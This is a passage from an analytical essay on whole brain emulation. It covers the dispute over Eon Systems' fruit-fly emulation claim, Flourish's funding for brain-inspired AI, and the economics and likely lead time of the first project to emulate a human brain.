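4. Ready-made controllers carry out the instructions, the body moves, and the fly senses something new.

Nearly all the parts came from academic work. The brain is the 2024 model by Shiu and colleagues. Each of its neurons adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. Mineault explains that every neuron has the same settings, and that the strength of a connection is its number of synapses, given a plus or minus sign and multiplied by one constant that the modellers found by trial and error.

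The visual system is Lappalainen's. Eon concedes that its activity is "somewhat decorative", because it hardly affects what the fly does. The body is NeuroMechFly, which a group at the Swiss university EPFL built to simulate how flies move and sense their surroundings. It has 87 joints and came with walking controllers, which Eon modified slightly.

Eon contributed the connection between brain and body, and it describes the project as an integration effort. It had also hired Shiu, the lead author of the project's most important component. Celera built on public work too, but it produced much of its own data, while Eon's fly needed no new scan.

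The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had released the code for its brain model, which followed the published 2024 paper, but not the new part that linked the model to the body. The blog post *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* reports that an annoyed outsider then rebuilt part of the demonstration from the company's description in about three days. This suggests that withholding the code protected very little, although a partial copy does not show that the whole demonstration was easy to build.

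### The dispute over the fly

Most of the criticism was that the brain model did very little. It selected among a few actions, and the body's controllers carried them out. A real fly uses about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord to turn a command to walk into leg movements, and Eon simulated none of these neurons. Eon also read only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that descend from a fly's brain.

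According to the essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a script with three rules (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) argues that the controllers would turn even random signals into plausible steps, and that the sandbox was so simple that there may have been only one sensible thing to do at each moment.

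Earlier virtual flies suggest that lifelike movement on a screen is weak evidence that anyone has captured a brain. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes one that walks and flies under the control of a neural network trained to copy the movements of real flies. According to a reader's comment under the essay, a few weeks before Eon, Chinese researchers had given a network the fly's own wiring and trained it to move a simulated body.

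The critics were judging what the video could prove, though, and did not measure how much the wiring contributed to the fly's behaviour. A simple test would be to scramble the connections, run the same body again and see whether the fly still finds the banana, but Eon reported no such comparison.

Eon's technical account was much more careful than its posts. In it, Eon wrote that it had set some of the links between brain and body by hand, and that learning, hunger, hormones and much else were missing. It also warned against treating the result as proof that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour. But in *Upload the Human*, an undated page that looks like a draft of its website, Eon claims that all the behaviours emerge from the connectome with no hand-coding and no machine learning. The technical account contradicts this, since the controllers had learned to move by imitating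 flies.

Andregg had also cited "91% behavior accuracy". The Verge could not establish what that meant (*No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, 2026), and Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, noted that Eon's technical account did not explain it. The draft website links the same figure to the 2024 paper, describing it as the share of the model's predictions about neural responses that matched real flies. If the figure comes from there, it describes an older experiment on a brain model without a body.

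The experts The Verge consulted wanted a full technical report that would let others reproduce the work. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said the company was "not even close" to capturing the fly's brain, because the model lacked neurotransmitters and the strengths of connections. This slightly understates what the model includes. It infers from the images whether each synapse excites or inhibits, and uses the number of synapses as a rough measure of strength. He is right, though, that nobody measured the actual strengths.

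Andregg stood by his claim. He told The Verge that he and his collaborators thought the fly was conscious "in a limited sense", and compared it to a minimum viable product. After hearing the experts' objections, he agreed that the fly was not a perfect replica but said that uploading comes in degrees. His critics replied that any model with some real wiring would then count as a partial upload, including Shiu's model before Eon embodied it.

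Eon had a partial brain emulation rather than a whole brain emulation. It modelled some aspects of a fly's brain, and Eon had connected it to a body. It wasn't a copy of any particular fly, because the parts came from several animals.

Shiu's model gave all neurons identical settings and still produced some lifelike results, though it could easily have produced none. This is modest evidence that wiring carries a good deal of the information, at least in flies.

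The affair also suggests that companies may overstate their progress. Bates said he understood that hype can help with fundraising, and a start-up with $3.5 million has more to gain from a headline than an institute with a public grant. A company's claim to have made the first sane human emulation would therefore not be enough to show that it had.

Carboncopies Foundation wants tests that compare a model's inner workings with those of the living animal. It runs a contest based on such tests, so it has an interest in them, but its examples are good. A fly has a ring of neurons that serves as a compass, and activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. Anyone could check whether this also happens in a virtual fly, and a well-made virtual body would not help an inaccurate brain model pass. A harder test would be whether the copy remembers something that the original fly had learned.

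### The two-year mouse

Eon says it will emulate a mouse brain within two years, or by early 2028 counting from the March announcements. Wissner-Gross wrote in a post that after the fly, the mouse was a question "of scale, not of kind". Futurism quoted the post at length and expressed little doubt about it.

There are good reasons to think he is wrong. As Mineault points out, fly brains are much alike from one animal to the next and their wiring determines most of what they do, while in the cortex of a mammal much of the function comes from learning. Eon's fly cannot learn. The company also has no finished public map to start from this time. (Untapped Ventures' post says that the Allen Institute and Princeton have already completed a mouse brain. They had mapped one cubic millimetre.)

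The draft website gives unconfirmed figures on Eon's progress. According to the site, Eon has scanned 1.35 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, 35% of all the neural tissue ever imaged, and scans about one more cubic millimetre every month. At that rate, a whole mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take over 40 years. To finish in two years, Eon would have to scan about twenty times faster from the first month, and that would leave no time for tracing or modelling. The company says that its rate is rising and that it has built a microscope at a hundredth of the usual cost, so a large increase is possible. It would still need far more money than its seed round raised, even if a first mouse connectome cost only $100 million, as in Schons's most hopeful projection.

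Another claim on the page is that Eon's AI predicts how neurons fire from their anatomy with 70% accuracy, and that only more data is needed to reach the quality required for an emulation. But the whole field lacks such data. The draft's forecast price for a human upload is $7 million in the second year and $100,000 in the sixth. Schons's figure for the first human connectome alone is about 14,000 times the $7 million price. Eon has shown nothing publicly that supports a forecast so far from everyone else's.

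### Flourish

Flourish has far more money and a different purpose. Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist, and Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, founded it in 2025. Reardon helped create Internet Explorer and later sold Meta a company whose technology now detects hand gestures from a wristband.

Flourish became publicly known about a year after its founding. On 30 April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said the company was in talks with investors. By June it had raised $500 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), which relied on a report in Wired. Bezos supplied about a fifth, and the other investors included GV, the health fund Catalio and Lux Capital, where Reardon is a venture partner.

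The round was more than 140 times Eon's seed funding. It also equals about one year of global spending on basic neuroscience, if the estimate in *State of Brain Emulation 2025* is right.

Flourish wants to make AI that needs much less electricity. The company says that a server-grade graphics processor uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain, and it hopes to cut the power that AI models draw by more than a factor of ten. It will set up its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes to find out how the brain uses so little energy. One subject will be cortical columns, groups of neurons that many scientists believe are a basic unit of information processing in the cortex.

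It expects a breakthrough within five years. Before then, it plans to sell a model that runs on consumer devices and keeps learning while in use. It is reportedly in talks with a chipmaker about a processor for the model.

IARPA asked the same question in the 2010s, but private investors are now paying for the work. MICrONS made its results freely available, whereas Flourish's investors presumably expect the company to keep at least part of what it finds. The company doesn't need a whole brain, let alone a particular person's. If it understood how a column learns, it could build that into an ordinary AI system. The chance to earn money from a small piece of the brain probably explains much of the difference between Flourish's funding and Eon's.

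Flourish could still matter a great deal to emulation. It wants machines to learn continuously, so it has a strong reason to look for the unknown rules by which synapses change. It could also afford the equipment for a serious mapping project, since Wellcome's estimate of the cost of imaging a whole mouse brain is about half of what Flourish raised. But if Flourish succeeds, it might remove much of the commercial reason to copy a person, because customers could buy cheap software that learns on the job.

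### Who leads at each step

| Sponsor | Organisation | Aim | Output by autumn 2026 | What outsiders can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic and government | FlyWire | Map of a fly's brain | Complete map, 2024 | The map |
| | MICrONS | Learn from cortex for AI | 1 mm³ of mouse cortex, with recordings | Data and online viewer |
| | BRAIN CONNECTS | Full mouse map, coarser human map | Work in progress | MICrONS, its forerunner, is open |
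| | Stanford Digital Brain Project | Predict human brain signals | First experiments | Promised data, models and code |
| Non-profit | Allen Institute | Brain science | Co-led MICrONS, tissue methods | Data and procedures |
| | E11 Bio | Routine mouse connectomes | Protein barcodes | Tools for public use |
| | Carboncopies | Whole brain emulation | Test contest, software | Contest and software platform |
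| | Foresight Institute | Bring the field together | Workshops, very small grants | Talks and reports |
| Commercial | Google Research | Mapping methods | Tracing software, help with fly maps | Published maps and methods |
| | Eon Systems ($3.5 million seed) | Upload a mouse, then people | Fly model joined to a body | Brain code; the link to the body was unreleased in March |
| | Nectome | Preserve brains | Preservation method | Some published research |
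| | Flourish ($500 million) | Energy-efficient AI | Laboratory planned | No release announced |

Academic and non-profit laboratories lead in scanning, and have produced the only complete maps of a brain as large as a fly's. They depend heavily on Google for tracing, though E11 may have the best chance of making tracing affordable for mammal brains. Academics also wrote the leading models of how the fly's neurons behave, but one of them, Shiu, has since moved to Eon, which was the first to publicly show such a model steering a body.

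The Fudan University team in China has the largest simulation. No organisation has a whole-brain model that learns. Flourish, the richest organisation looking for the rules of learning, has no plan to emulate a person.

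## What the first project could earn and what imitators would take

None of these organisations has committed anything near the tens of billions of dollars that Schons expects the first human emulation to cost. A company would spend that much only if it expected to earn the money back. In the exchange of November 2008, Hanson argued that the prize would be enormous but that the winner would keep only a small part of it. Shulman thought the winner could keep a great deal by keeping its work secret.

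### How many groups would try

In Hanson's scenario, investors first estimate their chances of producing emulations of different quality and cost. An emulation that costs more to run than any human worker earns, after adjusting for its speed, would have little direct value. Exclusive rights to one that costs less to run than most humans earn would be worth many trillions of dollars.

Hanson thinks a project with a 1% chance of success may be worth a trillion dollars to society. That requires success to be worth at least $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. But nobody would pay that much for the project. The investors would probably keep only a small fraction of the gain, and he doubts that anyone who controls a trillion dollars could be convinced, because too many clever-looking people make crazy claims. Once the same 1% chance costs less than a billion dollars, he expects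 dozens of groups to try, even if copycats are likely to profit more.

A project is worth funding if its cost is less than *p* × *s* × *V*, where *p* is its chance of success, *s* is the share of the value it would keep and *V* is the total value of success to everybody. If success is worth $10 trillion, and the project has a 1% chance of succeeding and would keep 2% of the value, it makes sense to spend up to $2 billion. The table shows how much this figure depends on the guesses behind it.

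| Chance of success | Keeps 0.1% of $10 trillion | Keeps 2% | Keeps 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 million | $200 million | $1 billion |
| 1% | $100 million | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 10% | $1 billion | $20 billion | $100 billion |

A $30 billion project, in line with Schons's guess, makes sense in only one of these nine cases. Companies are therefore unlikely to attempt the whole job until other people's work has raised the chance of success or lowered the remaining cost.

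The longer a company must wait for revenue, the less it can justify spending. If it spends its money at the start and gets paid ten years later, the $2 billion limit falls to about $770 million for investors who want a 10% annual return, and to about $320 million for those who want 20%. Hanson notes that investors rarely tolerate a decade of losses, and he expects most projects to fail within ten years and serve as warnings to the rest.

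Rivals further worsen a project's prospects. If thirty groups each had an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 26%. In practice, their chances would be closely linked. If detail in the brain turns out to matter at every scale, however small, all thirty groups will fail. If one group succeeds because scanning has become cheap, several others will probably succeed soon afterwards, and each will keep a smaller share of the earnings.

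### Renting the hardware and buying the fame

Miller argued that a group could build the first emulation more cheaply by renting better hardware to make up for worse software. A group with $300 million would need a computer for only about a thousand hours to prove that it had made an emulation, so buying one would be a waste. If it rented off-peak computing power, it could use roughly $3 billion worth of hardware for those hours. The first emulation might still be slow, perhaps taking ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one.

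Recent estimates suggest that he was, if anything, too cautious about computing. If an emulation at natural speed needs 10,000 to 40,000 top-end AI processors, each rented for about $2 an hour, running it for a thousand hours would cost $20–80 million. Running it more slowly would save little, because the group would still need most of those processors to hold the state of every synapse in memory.

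A thousand hours gives the emulation about six weeks of experience at natural speed, or about four days at a tenth of that speed. Four days would be enough to show that it can hold a conversation, but not that it learns properly and stays sane.

Nobody can rent a human brain scan in the same way. A scan would cost billions of dollars, so Miller's group could succeed only if somebody else had already published one, along with good cell models. In that case a fairly small sponsor could pay for the last step.

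Miller also thought that many firms and rich individuals would pay for the first emulation even if they expected to lose a lot of money, because its creators would win great prestige and be sure of a place in history. Prestige matters more than its size suggests, because the pioneer would keep it even if imitators took its customers. A billionaire who values that fame at $5 billion could reasonably put $500 million into a project with a 10% chance of being first, without expecting to sell anything.

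A false claim can take some of the fame, though, as Eon's claim about its fly did.

### Selling early or keeping quiet

Hanson expects that once a team has the first sane emulation, its main task would be making it cheaper. The team would try many ways of cutting corners in the program, checking each time that the emulation stayed sane. He thinks costs would fall by several factors of ten fairly easily, but that later gains would be harder and come mostly from many small improvements.

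A project would start selling emulated labor once its costs had fallen well below the wages of a profession whose members were willing to be scanned. The first seller might not be the project that made the first emulation, and it might not be the first to reach the much lower costs that would bring the largest revenues. Success would also depend on suppliers, distributors and regulators, and customers might need months or years to get used to emulated workers.

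Hanson's example is the computer pioneer Doug Engelbart, who foresaw the broad features of later computer tools but could not turn this foresight into success for his own team. Hanson still allows that the leading project might make many trillions of dollars more than its rivals.

Shulman thought the first company to develop the technology would do better to wait and improve its product than to sell early. A company earns the most from knowing how to make a cheap emulation while no one else does, partly because it can put emulated staff to work on the design. Intellectual property is not secure, so a company that sold the technology would soon lose control of it, and competitors would fill markets where the company could have been the only seller.

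Meanwhile, the company could sell what its emulations made. Shulman suggested books, music and computer games, sold online through an existing firm with no mention of who had created them. Yudkowsky pointed out that many software companies already keep their code private and sell services.

But early emulations would be very expensive to run. At the rental prices above, one would cost $20,000–80,000 an hour. If a senior professional costs $200 an hour, the price would have to fall 100- to 400-fold before ordinary professional work covered it. Hanson's several factors of ten would be enough, but a company that wanted to stay secret would have to pay for that improvement before it had much to sell.

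### What it costs to imitate

Both arguments depend on how cheaply rivals can follow. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, summarises his study with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. They asked firms what it cost to imitate each product legally and how long it took. The cost covered everything from applied research to building a factory and starting to market the product.

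On average, imitators spent about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long. The ratio varied a good deal between products, partly depending on how much of the innovator's budget had gone to research, presumably because an imitator can skip some of that research.

Patents raised the cost of imitation by less than 20% for 23 of the 33 products with available figures, though they at least doubled it for six. Rivals imitated about 60% of the patented products within four years.

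The riskier a project is, the more attractive it is to wait for someone else to succeed first. The 35% saving doesn't reflect this, because the study compares imitators with innovators who had succeeded. If a hundred companies each spent $2 billion on a 1% chance of success, they would together spend $200 billion for one expected success. An imitator who waited for that success would spend $1.3 billion.

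The time ratio can also mislead because Mansfield counts from when the imitator began its own research. A rival that had worked on emulation for years before the first success would follow it much sooner than the average ratio implies.

Mansfield also found that industries in which imitation is cheap tend to be less dominated by a few large firms, and that the relationship was surprisingly close. Separate work on more than 65 innovations in chemicals, oil, steel and drugs found that fewer than half of the new products increased the market share of the four largest firms. Both results fit Hanson's view that a great invention usually leaves room for competitors. Another result favours Shulman. Companies were more reluctant to take new manufacturing processes abroad than to take new products, because they found it harder to tell whether a foreign firm was illegally copying a process. A company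 that sold only its emulations' work would keep the emulations in its own building, where outsiders would find it difficult to inspect them.

### What happened to earlier pioneers

For a long time, surveys suggested that the first firm in a market usually does well. In the most widely used database, pioneers had about 30% of their markets. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, explain that such figures overstate pioneers' success because the databases left out firms that had gone under and relied on companies to say whether they had been pioneers. In one database, 52% of the firms said they had been.

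Golder and Tellis instead read what journalists and historians had written while each market was young. They examined about 500 brands in 50 product categories and identified the first seller in 36 of those categories. The early leaders, the firms with the largest market share while the market was first growing, had entered an average of 13 years after the first sellers.

| | First to sell | Early leaders |
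|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still the market leader | 11% | More than half |

In the 16 product categories that began after the Second World War, the typical pioneer led for only five years. Pioneers failed more often in durable goods such as computers and video recorders (67%) than in goods such as soap and soft drinks (28%). Golder and Tellis attribute this to faster technological change.

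Golder and Tellis count a pioneer as a failure when sales under its original brand name end. A critic quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1996) thought their 47% failure rate was too high, because many start-ups disappear by selling themselves at a profit. The founders of an emulation company would probably be happy with such a sale.

The comparison with early leaders also favors the leaders, since a firm has to succeed to be called one. It does not show that a company can improve its chances by waiting 13 years. The sample is not typical of all new technology either, because most of the products are consumer goods. Golder and Tellis also chose seven categories because they were known for a famous pioneer, though, which should have made pioneers look better.

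Large computers are a closer precedent. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania built the first working machine, ENIAC. Remington-Rand made the first sale in 1951, when the US Census Bureau bought a Univac. IBM entered in 1953 and dominated the market by 1955. Hanson likewise expects different organizations to be the first to build emulations, sell them and dominate the market.

Later firms often win because they start with better technology. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* examined 36 product categories and found that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where later generations of the technology were much better. Pioneers also did worse where buyers cared most about quality, and better where variety mattered more.

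Innovation can also overturn an old lead. *Late Mover Advantage* (1998) gives the example of Gillette, which overtook Star, the first maker of safety razors, by continually improving its own. If Hanson is right that the cost of running an emulation would fall by several factors of ten after the first success, emulation would be an extreme case of a technology that improves greatly after its first version. A company that built its business around the first design could be stuck with it.

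### What a pioneer could hold on to

Even so, some pioneers keep their lead. Golder and Tellis review the reasons, drawing partly on Lieberman and Montgomery's 1988 survey of the theory. A pioneer may stay ahead in technology, or buy up scarce assets before anyone else wants them. Customers who know its product works may not want to risk another, and changing supplier may be expensive.

Several of these reasons apply strongly to emulations. Customers would have good reason to prefer a provider whose emulations had stayed sane for years. An emulated accountant who had spent two years learning a firm's business would be hard to replace, especially if her memories stayed on the provider's computers. The pioneer might also sign exclusive contracts with the best people willing to be scanned.

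Computing capacity would be the most valuable scarce asset, and an emulation company might not own any. Economists call it a complementary asset, meaning something a seller needs besides the invention itself, such as factories, distributors or customer service. When rivals can easily copy an invention, much of the profit goes to the owners of the complementary assets.

Suppose the cost of running an emulation falls a thousandfold from today's mid-range estimate, to $40 an hour, and that the emulation does work worth $200 an hour. A company with no competitors could keep up to $160 of each hour's pay. If several companies had equally good emulations, they would bid the price down towards $40, and their customers would get the gain. If there were not enough processors, the rent on processors would rise instead, and the gain would go to their owners. Google and the other large computing firms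 could therefore profit from emulation without building one, and would be well placed to buy the company that did.

The emulation and the person whose brain the company scanned might also claim a share. Hanson considered several arrangements, from slavery to free emulations who rent their hardware or start life in debt. He said he preferred free emulations and that his main conclusions did not depend on which arrangement prevailed.

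The builder's share depends on whether it owns the emulation. An owner could keep everything the emulation earned beyond its running costs. If emulations could quit and work for someone else, the builder would be more like a landlord or a lender. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, list ten wrongs that a company could easily commit while making an emulation obedient, including brainwashing it and deceiving it about where it is. Laws against these practices would raise costs and slow development.

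### A worker that is also a file

An emulation is a file, so anyone with the file and enough processors can run another worker. Nobody in Mansfield's study could copy a drug factory that easily, so how much of the study's evidence applies to emulations depends on what the imitator has obtained.

- A rival with the complete program needs no research, no scan and no factory. Its cost of imitation is the price of the computers it runs on, and Mansfield's 65% is far too high.
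- A rival with the published scan still has to build the cell models and find the adjustments that make them work together. It knows that success is possible and may know roughly how the pioneer did it. Here 65% is a reasonable starting guess, though nobody has measured it for anything similar.
- A rival that only buys the emulation's work learns that the product exists and how good it is. It saves itself the risk of pursuing something impossible but must do almost all of the work.

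Bradley and Saad expect an emulation to need vastly more computing power to develop than to run. They conclude that its creators, unless they release it to everyone, could profit by selling its services on a large scale. Their paper includes a fictional emulation called Emma, whose makers combine scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma is incoherent at first and becomes a functioning mind only after millions of simulated years of trial and error. She then needs much more testing before anyone can hire her.

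If real development were anything like this, most of the money would go into adjustments that exist only in Emma's finished file. The pioneer would then have a strong reason to sell Emma's work but never the file itself, because a rival without the file would have to steal it or repeat nearly all the effort.

The evidence on market shares applies to emulations better than the evidence on costs does, because customers, later improvements and the other assets a seller needs matter just as much when the product is software. Personal computers depended on software, and MITS, which sold the first one in 1975, had lost the market to IBM by the time Golder and Tellis compiled their figures. However, a factory-made product has to be good and plentiful to dominate a market, and factories take time to build. A company with a cheap emulation could have as many workers as it had processors. It might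 serve a large part of the market within weeks, before anyone could overtake it, so past pioneers may be a poor guide to that case.

### Why imitators might keep the secret

Some imitators have reason to protect the pioneer's secret. *Innovation Beyond Patents* (Henry and Ruiz-Aliseda, 2012) starts from surveys in which managers rate secrecy and being early well above patents as ways to protect an invention. Companies also make their products hard to reverse-engineer. Chip makers seal important circuits in epoxy so that opening them destroys them, and software companies scramble their code.

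In the model, each company that has the technology can pay to hide it. If all of them do, the next imitator has to pay to work it out, but if even one does not, everyone else gets it free. An imitator who has just paid would like others to have to pay as well, while one who has not yet paid would rather let somebody else go first and get the technology free if they leave it unhidden.

Suppose there is one innovator and two possible imitators. A single seller would earn 100 in total, two sellers would earn 30 each, and three would earn 10 each. Hiding the method costs 10, and working out a hidden method costs 5 and takes no time.

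If the innovator does not hide the method, both imitators copy it at once and everyone earns 10. If the innovator hides it, the first imitator to act pays 5 to work it out. That imitator has no reason to spend another 10 on hiding the method, since the second would still find it worth paying 5 to work it out. The second therefore copies it for free and ends up with 10, while the first ends up with 5, so each waits for the other to go first. If future income loses 10% of its value a year, they wait five years on average. The innovator can expect to earn 40, or 30 after paying to hide the method, three times the 10 it would earn without hiding it.

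An innovator can do well even when imitation is instant and affordable. Henry and Ruiz-Aliseda find that the innovator's best protection tends to be expensive and rather weak, because imitators then don't pay for protection themselves, and each prefers to wait for another to imitate first. They could not test this because they had no data on what protection costs in real industries.

For emulation, the result depends on how much imitation costs compared with the profit. If, in the example, working out the method cost 0.1 instead of 5, the imitators would wait less than three weeks. With a stolen file, imitation would cost almost nothing and the profit would be very large, so nobody would wait. A rival that had to spend billions to recreate the emulation from public data might well hope that somebody else would do so first and that the method would leak. The argument also depends on every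 imitator wanting profit. A charity or university that worked out the method might publish it on purpose, which would end the pioneer's advantage that day.

Shulman's strategy therefore looks best for a company that keeps most of its know-how in private adjustments and sells only the emulations' work. Under other conditions, the record of past pioneers supports Hanson's view. A company that sold the program itself, or depended mainly on a public scan, would probably lose most of the market to rivals.

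### If AI does the work first

Hanson said in the 2008 discussion that his scenario assumed emulations would be the only form of machine intelligence. That assumption has not held, because companies already sell AI that writes, programs and answers questions, while nobody has emulated even a mouse brain. An employer considering an emulation would compare its price with that of AI as well as with a human wage.

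Emulations look expensive compared with AI models. At $10–30 per million tokens, the word fragments that such systems read and write, a leading AI model can produce a 2,000-word memo for less than ten cents. If an emulated person took three hours to write the same memo, it would cost $60–240, even if running costs had fallen a thousandfold to $20–80 an hour. Her memo might be better, but it would have to be much better to justify the price. The 20,000 or so processors that one emulation might need at first could instead run more than a thousand copies of a large AI model.

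Golder and Tellis define a market as a group of products that buyers see as close substitutes. If employers just want the work done, emulations and AI belong to the same market, and AI companies are its pioneers. An emulation company would then enter late with a more expensive product. Late entrants often win, but usually because their product is better or cheaper.

Suppose that AI reduces the value of emulated labour by 99%, from $10 trillion to $100 billion. With the same 1% chance and 2% share, a project would be worth only $20 million, the budget of a small focused research organisation. AI could also reduce the cost of emulation, and Bradley and Saad note promising ways to automate parts of the research. If the cost and the prize both fell a hundredfold, the case for entering would be as strong as before. But a project would still have to cut, stain and image a real brain, and AI helps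 less with that than with tracing neurons, so the prize will probably fall faster than the cost.

Hanson's prize could return if governments limited AI but not emulation. In Bradley and Saad's story, AI causes several catastrophes in the 2030s, and governments ban any system more advanced than the leading one of 2030. By 2080 emulation looks like the best route to a machine with general human abilities, and Emma's makers, who are technically a non-profit, have a huge backlog of orders. Bradley and Saad present the story as a way to examine ethical problems, not as a forecast. It also relies on emulation staying legal, which might not last. A government that had banned advanced AI partly because it replaced workers might not welcome an unlimited supply of emulated workers.

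Work that requires a human wouldn't earn the first project much either. Some clients may insist on a human lawyer or therapist no matter what AI can do, but they could hire a biological human, probably for less than an emulation.

Emulations of particular people are the most likely to keep their commercial value. AI can do an accountant's work, but it can't fulfill an accountant's wish to live on as a program. Eon's draft website forecasts a price of $7 million for an early upload and $100,000 for a later one. A thousand customers would bring in $7 billion at the first price, but only $100 million at the second. Customers would also have to pay for the computer, at $20–80 an hour. Running continuously for a year would cost about $175,000–700,000, so at first only rich people could afford it.

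This market requires a much better product than the labour market does. An employer might accept a competent mind assembled from many scans, as Emma was, but a customer who hopes to survive wants her own memories and character. In the story, Emma's makers are still far from being able to copy a particular person. Before selling its first upload, a company would therefore have to fund years of work on generic emulations, even though AI had made them nearly worthless as workers. It might sell intermediate results to AI companies, since Flourish's investors have already paid for research on how small parts of the brain learn.

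Other motives depend less on AI. Governments and charities such as Wellcome would still want to understand the brain and its diseases. People who want to upload themselves may be willing to donate as well as buy. The first team could still win the fame Miller described, though it might win less if AI systems did most of the research. The hope behind the Foresight workshop, that emulations could make advanced AI safer, is less secure because emulations would have to arrive before that AI.

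Cheap AI therefore makes it less likely that an ordinary company will pay for the first human emulation, and more likely that a government, a foundation or a very rich person will. After succeeding, a company that sells anonymous work would have reason to hide its emulation for as long as it could, but a donor who wants a place in history would have to announce it and let outsiders test it. Every rival would then know that a human brain can be emulated.

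## How far ahead the first project would be

A rival that learns a human brain can be emulated still has to emulate one. The winner's lead is the time between its first sane emulation and the next project's. In 2008 Hanson found it hard to see how the leading project could be much more than a year ahead. He didn't calculate the figure, but he said what it depends on.

### How many routes there are

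In Hanson's argument, the first project's lead depends partly on how many ways there are to build an emulation. If there are many very different ways, each project will probably have chosen its own, and when one succeeds, the others will have to retool before they can copy it. If there are only one or two, most rivals will already have the right machines and people. Hanson could not imagine many different approaches. He also expected news of a success, even a very expensive one, to attract enormous investment.

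In 2026 the main choice is between scanning with electron microscopes and scanning tissue swollen in a gel with light microscopes. The machines are very different, but a wiring map from either could be used with the same cell model, so Hanson's view mostly holds up. The exception is chemistry, which electron microscopes mostly miss. If the first working emulation depended on proteins that only labels in the swollen tissue can show, a rival that had finished a human scan with electron microscopes would have to start again with another brain. If a one-year human scan needs 16,000 light microscopes, as estimated, a rival with 4,000 would need four years.

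Switching to a different cell model mostly requires changing software. This might take a rival months if someone has told it which model works.

### A benchmark for the gap

Suppose *n* projects work independently, and each has the same constant chance of finishing in any given month, so their finishing times are exponentially distributed. If a project takes *T* years on average, its chance of finishing is 1/*T* per year. After the first one finishes, the remaining *n* − 1 have a combined chance of (*n* − 1)/*T* per year, so the average wait for the second is *T*/(*n* − 1) years.

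If *T* is ten years, the average lead is five years with three projects and one year with eleven. The actual lead can be much shorter or longer than the average. With eleven projects, the second has an 8% chance of finishing within a month of the first and a 14% chance of finishing more than two years after it.

Hanson's estimate of a one-year lead therefore fits a field of about eleven independent projects. But the formula assumes that every project eventually finishes, whereas Hanson expected dozens of groups to enter, each with perhaps a 1% chance of success. If thirty groups have independent 1% chances and at least one succeeds, the chance that a second also succeeds is 14%. So the winner would usually have no follower unless others learned from its success. Hanson's estimate depends much more on copying and new funding than on the number of groups that start.

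The next table adds copying to the benchmark, so the second emulation now arrives when another project finishes independently or when somebody has copied the first, whichever is sooner.

| Projects | Nobody can copy | Copying takes five years | Copying takes two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 5 years | 3.2 years | 1.6 years |
| Eleven | 1 year | 1 year | 10 months |

The number of routes matters a lot when there are few rivals. If many projects are competing, another one is about to finish anyway, so it makes little difference whether copying takes two years or five.

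The weakest assumption is that a project's chance of finishing stays constant, since a project that has worked for nine years should be closer to the end than one that has just begun. If finishing times follow a bell curve around ten years, with a standard deviation of three years, the average lead is about 2.5 years for three projects and 1.6 years for eleven. Extra rivals shorten the lead much less than they do under a constant chance, because the first of many projects to finish tends to be unusually fast.

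### What shortens the lead and what lengthens it

Projects often have to wait for the same thing. Suppose they all need a public human scan, which arrives after eight years, and then take two more years on average to finish. The benchmark then applies only to those last two years. With three projects, the lead falls from five years to one, and with eleven it falls to about ten weeks.

Unequal funding, by contrast, lengthens the average lead. If one of the three projects progresses four times as fast as each of the others, while the field's total effort stays the same, it wins two times in three, and its lead then averages ten years. Across all outcomes, the average lead rises from five years to eight.

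A project can also get ahead by keeping its results to itself. Kokotajlo (2019) offers a simple model of this for AI in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. Each project makes discoveries at its own rate and either publishes them for everyone to use or keeps them for itself. The project with the most private discoveries is ahead, and if it also makes discoveries slightly faster than the next project, its lead keeps growing. It doesn't have to outpace the rest of the world combined, because it can also use everything the others publish.

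Research published by outsiders shortens the first project's lead, even if the project and its nearest rival both keep their own discoveries private. Suppose, for illustration, that an emulation takes 100 discoveries, and that each year outsiders publish eight, the leader makes 2.5 and the rival makes two. The leader finishes after 9.5 years and the rival after ten, a lead of six months. If outsiders publish only four a year, the lead is 1.3 years, and if they publish nothing, it is ten years.

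One large private breakthrough can undo much of that. If the leader finds a trick that replaces 20 of the 100 discoveries, and outsiders still publish eight a year, its lead grows from six months to about 2.4 years.

Kokotajlo thinks that a leading AI project could run on money from investors or a government for about five years while keeping its discoveries to itself, and that it might get as much as three years ahead. He argues by analogy and is not very confident in the conclusion. An emulation project would find it harder to raise the money, because AI has already taken much of the project's intended market.

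### If computing arrives last

The kind of lead the first project would have depends largely on whether the scan, the cell models or the computer is ready last. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of online notes on part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says the order in which they are ready also determines how much warning the world gets.

If computing comes last, several groups will have everything else and will be waiting for the price of processors to fall. The richest group can afford to go first. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a group with twice its rival's budget goes two years earlier, and a group with ten times the budget goes between six and seven years earlier. (The lead is two years multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the budget ratio.)

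The rival is unlikely to wait that long. It knows how to build an emulation and lacks only money, and the first success is the best evidence it could show investors. The lead would shrink to the time it takes to raise the money and rent the machines, perhaps a year or less. Animal emulations would also have given rivals plenty of warning.

### If scanning arrives last

Scanning is slow physical work, and thousands of microscopes are hard to hide. Rivals would probably see a human scan coming years ahead, but their equipment would limit how fast they could produce their own. A project that started two years later with equal equipment would finish two years later.

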